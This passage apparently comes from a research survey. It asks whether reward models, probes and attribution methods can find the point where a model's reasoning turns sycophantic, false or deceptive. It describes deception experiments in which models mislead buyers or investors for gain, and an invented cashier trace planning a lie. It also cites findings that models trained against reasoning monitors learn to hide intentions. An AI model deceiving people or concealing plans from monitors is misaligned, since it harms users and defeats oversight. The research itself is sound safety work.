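$$R=w_1R_{\text{pressure}}+w_2R_{\text{evidence}}+w_3R_{\text{position}}+w_4R_{\text{fact}}-w_5R_{\text{agree}}.$$

The first two terms compare the response with one the model gave to the same evidence without pressure. The third applies when the evidence contradicts the user, and rewards the model for following the evidence. The fourth applies to questions with a verifiable answer. The last penalizes hedging and any endorsement of the user's opinion. A separate model estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another.

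Removing the agreement penalty raised the measured rate of hedging and endorsement from 0 to 0.29 and barely changed the other measures. This suggests that the reward terms have separate effects, although the measures closely resemble the rewards. A more independent test used prompts that suggest a wrong answer in a form not used in training. Across five models, the share of sycophantic answers fell by about 16 to 17 percentage points, for example from 71.5% to 55.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

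Gaebler and colleagues asked three models to rank responses by Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. They scored the responses on 89 behaviours and fitted a weight for each behaviour to each model's rankings. Even so, the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Because the weight was visible, they could replace it with a penalty. All three models then changed their ratings of a text less when the user claimed to like or dislike it, including for kinds of text absent from training.

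These rewards score whole responses, so they can show that a response gives in to the user but not where. But *TD-DPO* (2026) trains against sycophancy at the token level, in conversations about autism interventions. It reports that only about 60% of low-confidence and sycophantic tokens overlap, so looking for low-confidence tokens would be a poor way to find sycophantic ones.

### Which words in the prompt cause agreement?

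A different use of token scores is to look for the cause of agreement in the user's message. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, did this with integrated gradients, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. It starts from a neutral input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and averages the gradient along the way. The share of input component $i$ is

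$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the output to be explained. Averaging matters when an effect levels off. If $F=1-(1-x)^2$ and $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at the end is 0. A method that uses only the final gradient would give the input no credit. The average gradient along the path is 1, which matches the actual change.

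They applied this to prompts with a multiple-choice question, a fictitious expert's credentials and the expert's claim that a wrong answer is correct. The model answered with a single letter, and $F$ was its score for that letter. Summing the positive shares $A(t)$ of the tokens gives the Authority Share Index:

$$\text{ASI}=\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{expert}}\max(0,A(t))}{\sum_{t\in\text{expert}}\max(0,A(t))+\sum_{t\in\text{question}}\max(0,A(t))}.$$

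An index of 0.5 means that the question and the text about the expert contributed equally. The index was higher for sycophantic answers than for correct ones in 29 of the 30 combinations of five models and six prompt layouts, and 24 of the differences were statistically significant. In four of the five models, the expert's claim also contributed more relative to the credentials when the model gave in. This agrees with Islam and colleagues' finding that a bare statement of the wrong answer swayed models more than an appeal to authority did.

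Some of the difference in the index is expected, because a sycophantic answer is the letter the expert named and the expert's text naturally supports it. The study also didn't check whether the models knew the answers. When a model doesn't know the answer, the question can contribute little and the expert's share will be high, but following the expert is then fairly reasonable.

Nguyen and colleagues used the most influential tokens to build a change to the model's activations, which reduced sycophancy from 96% to 25% in the best case. Several other models also ended at 24–25%. Picking one of the four letters at random would give about the same rate, so we can't tell from the figure alone whether the models went back to the evidence.

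The index identifies a cause in the prompt, but it can't locate the point in the reasoning where a model gives in to the user, because these models wrote no reasoning before they answered.

### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study appears to have scored sycophantic traces with a PRM or a per-token reward and checked whether the score falls where the model gives in. Tiwari and colleagues list sycophancy among the known failures of reward models in general and describe PRMs as understudied compared with models that score outcomes.

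Duszenko's traces would be a good starting point, since they already have rollouts for every sentence. Researchers should also count how often those rollouts end in the user's answer, because the success rate can also fall when the model moves toward a different wrong answer. New rollouts around each candidate sentence would then confirm where the model really shifts toward the user's answer.

Several scores are worth testing on these traces. The first is an ordinary PRM, with and without the conversation in its input. The second is the implicit reward from preference training, which may well have the wrong sign. The third is the log-ratio between Mohsin and colleagues' trained model and its starting point, which would be an implicit reward for resisting pressure. The fourth is a privileged-context score with the user's suggestion as the hint, which follows directly from defining sycophancy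 as a response to pressure. This score would probably also be high for "the user thinks it is D, but that is wrong", because the model could hardly write that without the suggestion.

The test for each score is how often its largest change comes at the confirmed turn. The text classifier and a rule that always picks the sentence a tenth of the way through the trace are better comparisons than random guessing, which is too weak because anchors cluster near the start. With 101 sycophantic traces, a hit rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, small enough to detect a large advantage.

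The most important control is a matching set of conversations in which the user's suggestion is correct. A score that falls whenever the model agrees with the user only detects agreement. A useful score would fall when the model accepts a wrong suggestion against the evidence and stay level when it accepts a correct one.

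## Can they find false or deceptive content in the reasoning?

A trace can contain a subtle falsehood or a plan to tell someone a falsehood. In the ticket problem, suppose the model writes that taking a fifth off is the reverse of adding a fifth, so it divides 180 by 1.2 and gets 150. The division is correct, but the rule is wrong despite sounding right, and the model calculates the buyer's change as 50 instead of 56. A good correctness score should fall at the sentence that states the rule.

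Suppose the model is the cashier and earns a bonus on whatever stays in the till. It works out that the change is 56, notes that the buyer has probably not done the sum, and decides to say 50. The arithmetic is correct, the remark about the buyer is plausible, and the decision serves the cashier's goal. Only the message to the buyer is false, so a score for the correctness of each step could be high throughout the trace. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, describes harder cases. The reasoning may be technically valid but focus on considerations that suit a hidden goal, or omit the steps that would reveal it.

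### Subtly false statements

PRMBench, a set of altered solutions from Song and colleagues, has a category called deception resistance. In its 750 solutions, GPT-4o altered statements so that they still look right but are slightly wrong. None of the solutions involves an intention to deceive, so the category tests only whether a scorer can detect false steps.

The table compares its PRMScores with those for two other categories. Random guessing gets 50.

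| Scorer | Subtle falsehoods | Confident falsehoods | Missing conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.1 | 86.1 | 81.6 |
| Open PRMs, average | 59.5 | 64.2 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 71.2 | 78.6 | 60.3 |
| Open language models as judges, average | 54.5 | 58.2 | 51.2 |
| Proprietary language models as judges, average | 65.6 | 70.7 | 61.6 |

The best PRM did better on subtle falsehoods than every language model in the comparison. GPT-4o scored only 65.7, although it had written the false statements itself. For the average PRM, this category was about as hard as the four categories that test whether steps are true and consistent. But the PRM average is uncertain because the paper gives two very different results for the Skywork PRMs. Their scores are 63.3 and 65.8 in the summary but 32.3 and 37.4 in the detailed results, and using the detailed scores would lower the average to 55.3.

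The detailed results are more useful than the PRMScore for locating errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged the first false step in 55.9% of the solutions with subtle falsehoods and in 73.7% of those with confident ones. It also rejected 6.1% of the sound steps in the solutions with subtle falsehoods. About seven sound steps come before the first false one. If the false alarms were independent, the PRM would reject at least one of these steps in more than a third of the solutions, and its earliest flag would be in the wrong place. Other PRMs miss far more. ReasonEval-7B, for example, flagged the first false step only 24.6% of the time.

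Song and colleagues also built a version with problems from biology, chemistry and physics. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 76.6 to 77.6 on subtle falsehoods there, higher than in mathematics, while the average PRM scored 53.1 to 55.2. The comparison with mathematics is rough because the science solutions are about half as long and contain slightly more errors. Still, the scores suggest that a PRM trained on mathematics can notice false statements in other sciences.

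### Training on errors that become subtler

A fixed set of training errors can't prepare a PRM for mistakes that are subtler than those in the set. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, therefore trained a PRM against a second model, a generator that learns to fool it. The generator rewrites a correct step from a worked solution, and the PRM judges whether the new step is correct. The PRM gains a point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong. The generator gains a point when the PRM accepts a false step, gets nothing when the PRM catches it, and loses a point if the rewritten step is still correct. A program decides which steps are correct by comparing their wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution.

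The generator's errors became subtler over time. On a problem about dice, it first miscounted the odd faces. Later it misread the problem in ways that looked consistent, and eventually it took a plain average of probabilities where the problem required a weighted one. Half of the reasoning steps used to train the PRM were correct. The rest came from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM would still detect the simpler errors.

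Juneja and colleagues then used the PRM to guide four other models as they solved problems. They report that accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest competing PRM, and 5.3 points higher on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The simple average gains calculated from their main table are smaller, at 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench. Weighting the problem sets by size might explain part of the difference.

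These gains are in solving problems, and the PRMBench results showed that such gains are weak evidence about locating errors. A comparison with human step labels from PRM800K is more direct, and the new PRM had the highest accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on it. In one example, a solution cancels a common factor at a point where the factor is zero, yet still reaches the right answer. The new PRM flagged this step, but the strongest competitor missed it. Rollouts would probably miss this kind of error too.

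The new PRM still missed errors where a theorem was applied without its conditions being met. For instance, it accepted the use of a test for alternating series on a series that doesn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the generator seldom produced such errors, so the PRM had little chance to learn them. The PRMs in PRMBench were also weak at detecting missing conditions. Training two models against each other also takes more compute than training one on a fixed dataset, although the finished PRM takes no more compute to run.

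People can't reliably catch what a PRM misses, because models can learn to produce wrong reasoning that readers trust almost as much as honest reasoning (Shen, Wang and colleagues, *DecepChain*, 2026).

Even a scorer that recognised every false sentence would not test what the true sentences are for, so it would miss the problem with the cashier's reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a reward that checks whether the supplied context supports each sentence of the reasoning and applies the result to that sentence's tokens. In training, the model learned to write correct sentences that added nothing, so the method needed a further penalty for repetition.

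### Five settings in which deception pays

To find where a model starts deceiving, researchers need traces in which they know it deceived someone. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) introduces five settings in which the model has information that another party lacks and can gain by misleading that party. A program with access to the full state of each setting labels the result, so nobody has to judge whether a text seems deceptive.

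| Setting | What the model knows | Why deception pays | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff, a card game | Its own cards | It can get rid of cards that don't fit | Playing a card that doesn't match the announced rank |
| Maze guide | The whole maze | Its earnings grow with the time the explorer spends inside | Recommending a move that is not on a shortest route |
| Investment adviser | Returns, risks and commissions | The worst product pays the highest commission | Recommending that product |
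| Used-car sale | The car's defects | It wants to sell at the current price | Concealing the defect that the buyer asks about |
| Job offer | Its real alternatives | A better rival offer may raise its pay | Claiming a better offer than it has |

In one investment prompt, a structured note has a lower expected return than cash and thirteen times the volatility. The adviser earns $3,500 from the note, $120 from a bond and nothing from cash.

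The prompts tell the model to pursue its own gain but never ask it to deceive. Two of them, however, list a deceptive act among the permitted actions. The car seller must choose between disclosing an issue and concealing it, and the job candidate may reject an offer while claiming to have a higher one. The experiments therefore show how models reason when deception is an available option, but are weaker evidence of whether models would think of it unprompted.

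The labels record what the model did, which is not always what it intended. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that any detour in the maze counts as deceptive, even if the model just chose badly. This is less of a problem in the other settings, especially the car sale, where the model chooses an option explicitly named as concealment.

### Where the traces turn

The experiments used four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Merrill and Srivastava sampled several responses from the same starting state and, when some were honest and others deceptive, kept one of each. This gave 2,500 honest and 2,500 deceptive traces for each model in each setting, or 100,000 in all.

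They then cut a trace after sentence $k$, sampled 50 continuations, and computed the deception rate and its change:

$$D_k=\frac{\text{number of deceptive continuations}}{50},\qquad \Delta_k=D_k-D_{k-1}.$$

A sentence with $\Delta_k>0.3$ is a commitment point, which they call a deceptive commitment juncture, and one with $\Delta_k<-0.3$ is a turn towards honesty. The standard error of a difference between two such rates is at most about 0.10, so chance alone would rarely produce a change this large.

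Testing every sentence would have taken too much compute. For deceptive traces, a search first looks for the earliest point where more than half of the continuations are deceptive, then tests more sentences where the deception rate rises most. It tests about 15 points per trace, and the traces average 43 to 70 sentences. Like the search in the Phi-4 work, it can miss a rise and fall between two tested points.

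| Model | Deceptive traces with a commitment point | Average position in the trace | Honest traces with a turn towards honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% |

When a commitment point exists, it comes on average 57–67% of the way through the trace, whereas Duszenko's sycophantic anchors were most common near the beginning. But three of the four models have no commitment point in most of their deceptive traces, so a search for one decisive sentence would usually find nothing, or a sentence that made only a modest difference.

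As with Duszenko's anchors, the starting deception rate probably explains much of the variation. If the model would deceive eight times in ten at the start, the rate can rise by only 0.2 in a deceptive trace but fall by 0.8 in an honest one, so a sharp turn is much more likely in the honest trace. The results for single settings fit this explanation. In the job-offer setting, R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a commitment point in 4.1% of its deceptive traces and a turn towards honesty in 71.0% of its honest ones. In the maze, the corresponding figures for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were 81.8% and 1.6%. A deceptive trace without a commitment point may therefore come from a model that was already likely to deceive before it began reasoning.

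The commitment sentences are often unremarkable. In one maze trace, the model concludes that "choosing RIGHT seems reasonable", and in an investment trace, it decides that the adviser should recommend the second option. A checker looking for false statements would have little reason to reject either sentence without information about how the recommendation affects the other party.

### Do people see the same turn?

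Merrill and Srivastava tested their commitment points in two crowdsourced studies, each with 100 traces and five workers per trace. In one study, workers read an extract and predicted what the model would do. When the extract stopped just before the commitment sentence, a majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases and found the rest unclear. When the extract included that sentence, 78.7% of the majority votes were for deception.

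In the other study, workers read the full reasoning and marked the earliest sentence at which the decision became clear. Among the traces where they chose a sentence, the majority agreed with the automatic method 96.8% of the time. That figure excludes the 34.2% of responses in which workers found no clear decision. If those counted as misses, agreement would be closer to two thirds. Individual workers agreed with the method less often than majorities did, 63–88% of the time depending on the model.

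The studies support the claim that many commitment points are where the model states its decision in words. They don't test the deceptive traces without such a point, which are the majority for three of the models.

The number of continuations seems adequate. In a separate check on 100 Bluff traces, Merrill and Srivastava sampled 100 continuations after every sentence and compared smaller samples with the full set. Samples of 50 located a large jump to within one sentence in 94.4% of cases, and samples of 10 did so in 74.0%. The smaller samples came from the same 100 continuations, so these figures overstate how well two independent measurements would agree.

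### Which signals carry over to a new setting?

It would help to recognise a commitment point from the trace so far, without rollouts. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four settings and tested them on the fifth. The table gives their AUC (chance is 0.5) for telling commitment points from other sentence boundaries.

| Information used | Lowest of four models | Highest of four models |
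|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies in the latest sentence | 0.482 | 0.544 |
| Word frequencies in the whole text so far | 0.470 | 0.530 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.645 | 0.714 |
| Attention patterns | 0.641 | 0.729 |
| Attention patterns and compressed activations | 0.701 | 0.755 |

Word frequencies were almost useless in a new setting because the vocabulary of deception changes with the subject. Commitment sentences mention commissions in the investment setting and concealment in the car sale. A list of suspicious words would therefore not work, but a reward model still might, since it processes sentences in context and could detect a plan to mislead in unfamiliar words.

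The most useful attention features measured how strongly the model attends to the sentence it is writing compared with earlier text, and how that balance shifts from one sentence to the next. When trained on only one setting, the best combination still reached an AUC of 0.654 to 0.714. Even an AUC of 0.755 is too low to locate commitment points reliably, because they are rare among sentence boundaries, so most alarms would be false.

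There is also some doubt about what these features detect. Similar features predicted turns towards honesty about as well, with an AUC of 0.660 to 0.711 for attention alone. The two kinds of turn had separate classifiers, and both may simply detect that the model has settled on a course of action. A monitor for deception would have to distinguish a decision to mislead from a decision to be honest.

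### Changing a few attention heads

Merrill and Srivastava also tested whether a small part of the network supports the turn to deception. They looked at attention heads, the units through which a model draws on earlier tokens. At each commitment point, they paired the deceptive sentence with an honest one that the model had produced from the same preceding text. They then replaced the activity of selected heads during the deceptive sentence with those heads' activity during the honest one, and measured how far the average probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens fell.

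They chose the smallest set of heads that halved this probability on Bluff. Changing those heads reduced it by 45.5–75.4% in new Bluff traces. The table shows the reductions from changing the same heads in the other settings.

| Model | Share of heads changed | Activity from an honest sentence | Activity from unrelated deceptive sentences | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.1% | 52.8% | 18.7% | 12.6% |
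| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 3.3% | 48.2% | 20.6% | 11.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.8% | 30.7% | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8.3% | 77.3% | 69.1% | 28.8% |

The heads clearly matter more than random ones, and they matter in settings that weren't used to choose them. It is less clear that they carry information about honesty or deception specifically. For GPT-OSS-20B, activity from unrelated deceptive sentences had almost the same effect as activity from honest ones. For the Qwen models, the difference is large, but the honest sentence came from the same trace and the deceptive ones came from other traces, so the matching context could explain part of it. A differently worded deceptive sentence from the same point in the trace would be a better control.

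A lower probability for one sentence also doesn't mean less deception, because the model could express the same plan differently. In a further experiment, Merrill and Srivastava measured the behaviour of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B directly. They averaged the difference between honest and deceptive activity in the selected heads and added it during the first 50 tokens after a cut, using ten starting points with high deception rates in each setting. The average deception rate fell modestly, from 63.0% to 51.9%. They attribute the modest drop to the short intervention, since the model can return to its plan afterwards.

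### The deception rate as a reward

The deception rate can serve as a per-token reward if honesty takes the place of the correct answer. Give a trace an outcome reward of 1 if it ends honestly and 0 if it ends in deception. The value after sentence $k$ is then $1-D_k$. If $D_0$ is the deception rate before the first sentence, the advantages and their sum are

$$r_k=-(D_k-D_{k-1}),\qquad \sum_k r_k=D_0-D_{\text{end}}.$$

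The same definition works for single tokens. Here is the cashier's trace with invented deception rates, starting from 0.20:

| Text | Is it correct? | Deception rate afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change is 200 − 144 = 56 | Yes | 0.20 | 0 |
| My bonus depends on what stays in the till | Yes | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| The buyer probably hasn't done the sum | Plausible | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| I'll say 50 | A plan, neither true nor false | 0.95 | −0.55 |
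| Message to the buyer: "Your change is 50" | No | 1 | −0.05 |

A correctness score would fall only at the message, but most of the failure already shows up in the deception rate one line earlier, where the model forms the plan.

These measurements take a lot of computation. Merrill and Srivastava generated 91.5 billion tokens, which took about 24 graphics processors six weeks. Each trace took roughly 15 minutes on one processor, and they measured only 15 points in it. Measuring every sentence would take three to five times as long, and measuring every token perhaps ten to twenty times longer again. A developer who wanted such rewards for training would need this much processor time for every attempt.

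A network trained to predict the deception rate from the text would take less compute to use. It would resemble a PRM with soft rollout labels, and it could be trained on the 1.46 million sentences that Merrill and Srivastava measured. The results across settings suggest that it would have difficulty with new situations. Any version also needs a reliable label for the outcome. A program can check whether a card matches its announced rank, but in ordinary conversation perhaps nobody knows what the model concealed.

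Penalizing deceptive reasoning can also change what models write. *From Hallucination to Scheming* cites experiments by Baker and colleagues in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide their intentions while still exploiting the reward. The rollout-based reward gives less incentive to hide a plan, because a deceptive trace loses $1-D_0$ in total whether or not it mentions the plan. But if the cashier's trace omitted "I'll say 50", the largest fall would come at the message instead, and the reward would no longer show where the decision came from.

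### Has anyone tested a trained reward model on such traces?

A literature search found no test of a trained reward model on intentionally deceptive reasoning traces. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), which proposes a separate monitor for unsafe reasoning, notes that developers did not build PRMs to detect manipulated or unsafe reasoning chains. The PRMBench results concern false steps in mathematics, not intentional deception.

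Some reward models would probably score deception favourably. The investment prompt makes commissions the goal and gives a 40% chance that the investor checks the advice, in which case the adviser earns nothing. Recommending the structured note therefore earns $2,100 on average that month, compared with $72 for the bond. If a reward model estimated success at this goal, its score would rise at the sentence where the adviser settles on the note. Even a PRM that scores only correctness might rate that sentence highly, because the choice follows from the instructions.

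Merrill and Srivastava's traces would make this straightforward to test. Researchers could score each trace with several reward models and count how often the largest drop in score comes at the measured commitment point. They should run the same test on the turns towards honesty, because a score that drops whenever the model commits to a course would locate many deceptive turns without distinguishing them from honest ones. The maze traces need separate treatment, because a PRM could flag a detour as a bad route rather than as deception.

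## How do they compare with probes, attribution methods and monitor models?

PRMs and implicit rewards use the text of a trace and its token probabilities, so they can miss a plan that the model never writes down. Probes read the model's internal activations instead. Attribution methods measure how one part of a text or computation affects another. Monitor models read the trace and describe any problems in words.

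No study appears to have tested per-token rewards, probes, attribution methods and monitor models on the same traces. Several studies compare two or three methods directly, and their results deserve more weight than comparisons across papers, because papers differ widely in trace length, what counts as the fault and how close a guess has to be. All of these affect the hit rate.

### Probes that predict failure

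The simplest probe is a weighted sum. If $h$ is the list of activations at one token, the probe estimates

$$P(\text{wrong answer})=\sigma(w^\top h+b),$$

and training on traces with known outcomes sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model produces the activations anyway. But it requires access to those activations, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

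Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained such a probe on the last token of solutions to 100 competition problems and tested it on 200 others. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was 0.95, where chance is 0.5. On the same test problems, agreement among five attempts had an AUC of 0.82, and the model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.67. The probe's AUC for four other models was between 0.72 and 0.85.

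In a smaller sample, a probe on the first reasoning step alone had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given the text of that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors and conceal them. But the probe may just recognise problems that the model usually gets wrong, because the activations at the first step also contain information about the problem.

Their own control supports this. They sampled five attempts at each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In four models, the wrong attempts had error scores 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher, which corresponds to an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.69 if the scores are roughly normally distributed. In a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the wrong attempts scored slightly lower. Much of the 0.95 therefore probably comes from differences in score between hard and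 easy problems.

This would also explain why the probe helped little in choosing among attempts. When the 3B model made twelve attempts per problem, picking the one with the lowest error score gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote.

The probe can locate a fault only if its score changes where the fault occurs. In the 3B model, the gap between the average scores of failed and successful traces was largest at the first step, while in a 7B model it grew gradually. These averages could hide sharp changes in individual traces. The study also didn't compare the scores with marked errors.

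Yuan and colleagues also tried to repair the reasoning. Removing the probe's direction from the activations during generation changed accuracy by −6 to +4 percentage points. Blending in activations from a correct attempt did much more damage, in one case reducing accuracy to zero. They conclude that the signal indicates failures but doesn't cause them. That may be right, but blending in activations from a different text could disrupt any computation, so the blending test is weak evidence about the error signal. In a related test, subtracting the direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, although those percentages suggest a sample of only about 15 problems.

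### Probes that try to name the step

A more direct test comes from Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They used two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. They divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and sampled 4 to 16 rollouts at about every second step. From the success probabilities $V_t$ they computed the best value still to come,

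$$V^*_t=\max_{t'\ge t}V_{t'},$$

and defined the fault as the first step at which $V^*_t$ is 0.1 or less. The maximum allows for recovery, since a step counts only if the success probability never rises above 0.1 again. In the ticket trace this would be S5, because success is still 0.12 after S4. The definition thus gives a different place from both the largest fall, at S2, and the first false statement, at S3.

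In the data for the 4B model, about 39% of the failed traces had such a step partway through. More than half had almost no chance of reaching a correct answer from the start, and in the rest a correct answer stayed within reach at every point measured. Searching for the largest fall would have picked out a step in every failed trace.

The main probe, the pointer probe, learns from examples to locate the fault in a finished trace. Subhnil and colleagues compared it with a rule that ignores the activations and always picks the step a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. With a fraction of 0.7, for example, the rule picks step 14 of a 21-step trace. They counted a guess as correct if it was within two steps of the fault.

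| Model and probe | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, pointer probe | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 4B, pointer probe, second set of rollouts | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| 8B, probe trained to predict rollout success | 40.5% or 42.9%, depending on its inputs | 50.3% |

In the first comparison, the pointer probe did worse than the rule in all ten runs. Averaging five probes did better than the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings, so the activations may contain a little information about where the reasoning goes wrong. Even a correct guess is imprecise, because a window of five steps covers at least 2,000 tokens.

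Another probe in the study comes close to a per-step reward. It was trained only on whether final answers were right or wrong, and it picked the step where predicted success dropped most. It also did worse than the length rule in every run. But the definition of the fault puts this method at a disadvantage. The best value still to come was usually low just before the fault, so the largest drop had often happened earlier. The result shows that the largest drop is a poor guide to the last chance of success, but it doesn't show whether the method would have found the first mistake.

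Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noise in the labels limited all the probes. They labelled 815 traces twice, using separate rollouts, and the two labels disagreed about the kind of failure for 84 of them. Each rollout also stopped at 4,096 tokens, so some traces may count as hopeless only because the model ran out of tokens. A search that directly used the stored rollouts located the fault to within two steps in 80.4% of the 4B traces, examining an average of 6.6 points per trace. But those rollouts also defined the correct location, so this isn't a fair comparison with the probes.

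A probe's scores, like per-token rewards, depend on the training target. With an 8B model, a probe trained on final answers usually rated traces that had become hopeless as more likely to be correct than traces that could still have recovered (AUC 0.76). A probe using the same activations but trained partly on rollouts tended to rank the traces the other way round (AUC 0.40).

The probe's advantage over text was also small in this study. It predicted whether the answer was right with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier using eleven text features, such as the number of sentences and the frequency of backtracking. The advantage was clearer for Merrill and Srivastava's predictors of deceptive commitment, but Duszenko's sycophancy probes did worse than word counts for one model.

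### Verifying a step from the computation behind it

A probe can show that certain activations correlate with errors, but not how those activations arose. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried to classify the computation itself. They applied their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

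CRV first makes the model easier to interpret. Each layer contains a block called a multilayer perceptron, in which most units are active at once and few have a clear meaning. CRV replaces each block with a transcoder, a network that imitates the block's output using 131,072 features, at most 128 of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as multiplication.

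At the end of each reasoning step, CRV traces the model's next-token prediction back to the features and earlier tokens that contributed most to it. This produces an attribution graph, whose arrows show how strongly one part influenced another. CRV keeps the parts that account for most of the influence (about 80%, for example) and summarises them in a list of numbers, including how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely the graph is connected. A standard classifier then learns to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

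The tests used logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems, with each trace cut off after its first error. All the methods in the table scored the same steps.

| Method | Logic, AUC | Arithmetic, AUC | GSM8K, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV, trained on the same kind of task | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| CRV, trained on arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| CRV, trained on GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
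| Energy, a score from the model's raw outputs for all next tokens | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the most likely next token | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Linear probe on the step's average activations | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

CRV did best on every task it had trained on. The comparison did not include a PRM or an implicit reward, and the closest methods it included were two scores based on the model's outputs. The linear probe was a weak baseline. For logic and GSM8K, its best version used representations from before the model had done any processing, so it amounted to an average over the words in the step. We can't conclude from this that attribution graphs contain more information about errors than activations do.

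An AUC of 0.92 still leaves many false alarms when errors are rare. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, and catching 95% of those errors meant also flagging 37% of the correct steps. About 97 of every 100 flagged steps would be correct.

The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks. One trained on arithmetic did worse on GSM8K than the energy score, which needs no training. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the accuracy (0.91 on arithmetic and 0.71 on GSM8K), so one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it has examples of each.

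On GSM8K, CRV's accuracy was 0.70 whether it built the graph before the step was written or at the end of the step. It may therefore detect that the next step is likely to go wrong, much as the success probability in the ticket trace falls at S2, before anything false appears. But in arithmetic, building the graph at the end of the step raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.92.

The labels add some uncertainty. The GSM8K labels came from a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B. In a check on the other two tasks, people agreed with the judge on 84% of steps, but agreement was weak after correcting for chance (0.26, where 1 is perfect). This correction lowers the score sharply when one label is much more common than the other. Most disagreements were about steps after the first error, and CRV's dataset leaves those steps out.

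Unlike the other methods, CRV can be used to change the computation. In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After adding 5 and 9, it multiplied 14 by 7 and skipped the second addition. CRV flagged the step, and the graph for that step contained an unusually active feature that Zhao and colleagues associate with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer. In a second case, they corrected a misread minus sign by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

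This comes close to finding the event in the network that caused a failure, which no token score can do. But these are two selected examples without a success rate. Switching off a multiplication feature would probably stop the model from multiplying whether or not multiplying was a mistake, so the experiment is better evidence about what caused the step than about whether the classifier works. The method also takes too much computation for routine use, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

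### Which earlier steps does a step depend on?

Someone who finds a wrong step often wants to know where it came from. AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), estimates how much each step depends on every earlier one. It requires only the token probabilities, not the model's activations.

The method divides the prompt and the trace into units, such as sentences. Let $\ell_t$ be the average log-probability of the tokens in unit $t$, and let $z_s$ be 1 if the earlier unit $s$ is present and 0 if it has been deleted. AttriCoT's causal model of the trace is then

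$$\ell_t=\gamma_t+\sum_{s<t}\beta_{s,t}\,z_s,$$

with a separate equation for every unit of the output. In the default version, AttriCoT deletes one unit at a time and runs the model over the remaining text. Without the optional penalty on large coefficients, $\beta_{s,t}$ is simply the fall in $\ell_t$ when unit $s$ is missing. A prompt of three sentences and a trace of five steps take eight such runs, plus one for the original text.

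In the ticket trace, deleting S3 ("a fifth of 180 is 30") should make S4 ("180 − 30 = 150") much less probable, and deleting S4 should do the same to "the change is 50". Someone who knows that 50 is wrong could follow these links back to S3. But S4 also depends on S1, which correctly gives 180. AttriCoT measures only dependence, so another method is needed to identify which of these steps is false.

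To test the scores, Wei and colleagues deleted the units that each method ranked as most influential and measured how far the log-probability of the later text fell. They summarised the falls as the area under a curve, where higher is better. On GSM8K traces by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek, AttriCoT scored 231. A related masking method by Bogdan and colleagues scored 196, and the larger model GPT-OSS-120B, which ranked the units when given the trace and a worked example, scored 136. AttriCoT outscored every method except a version of itself that needs more computation in nearly all combinations of four models and five datasets.

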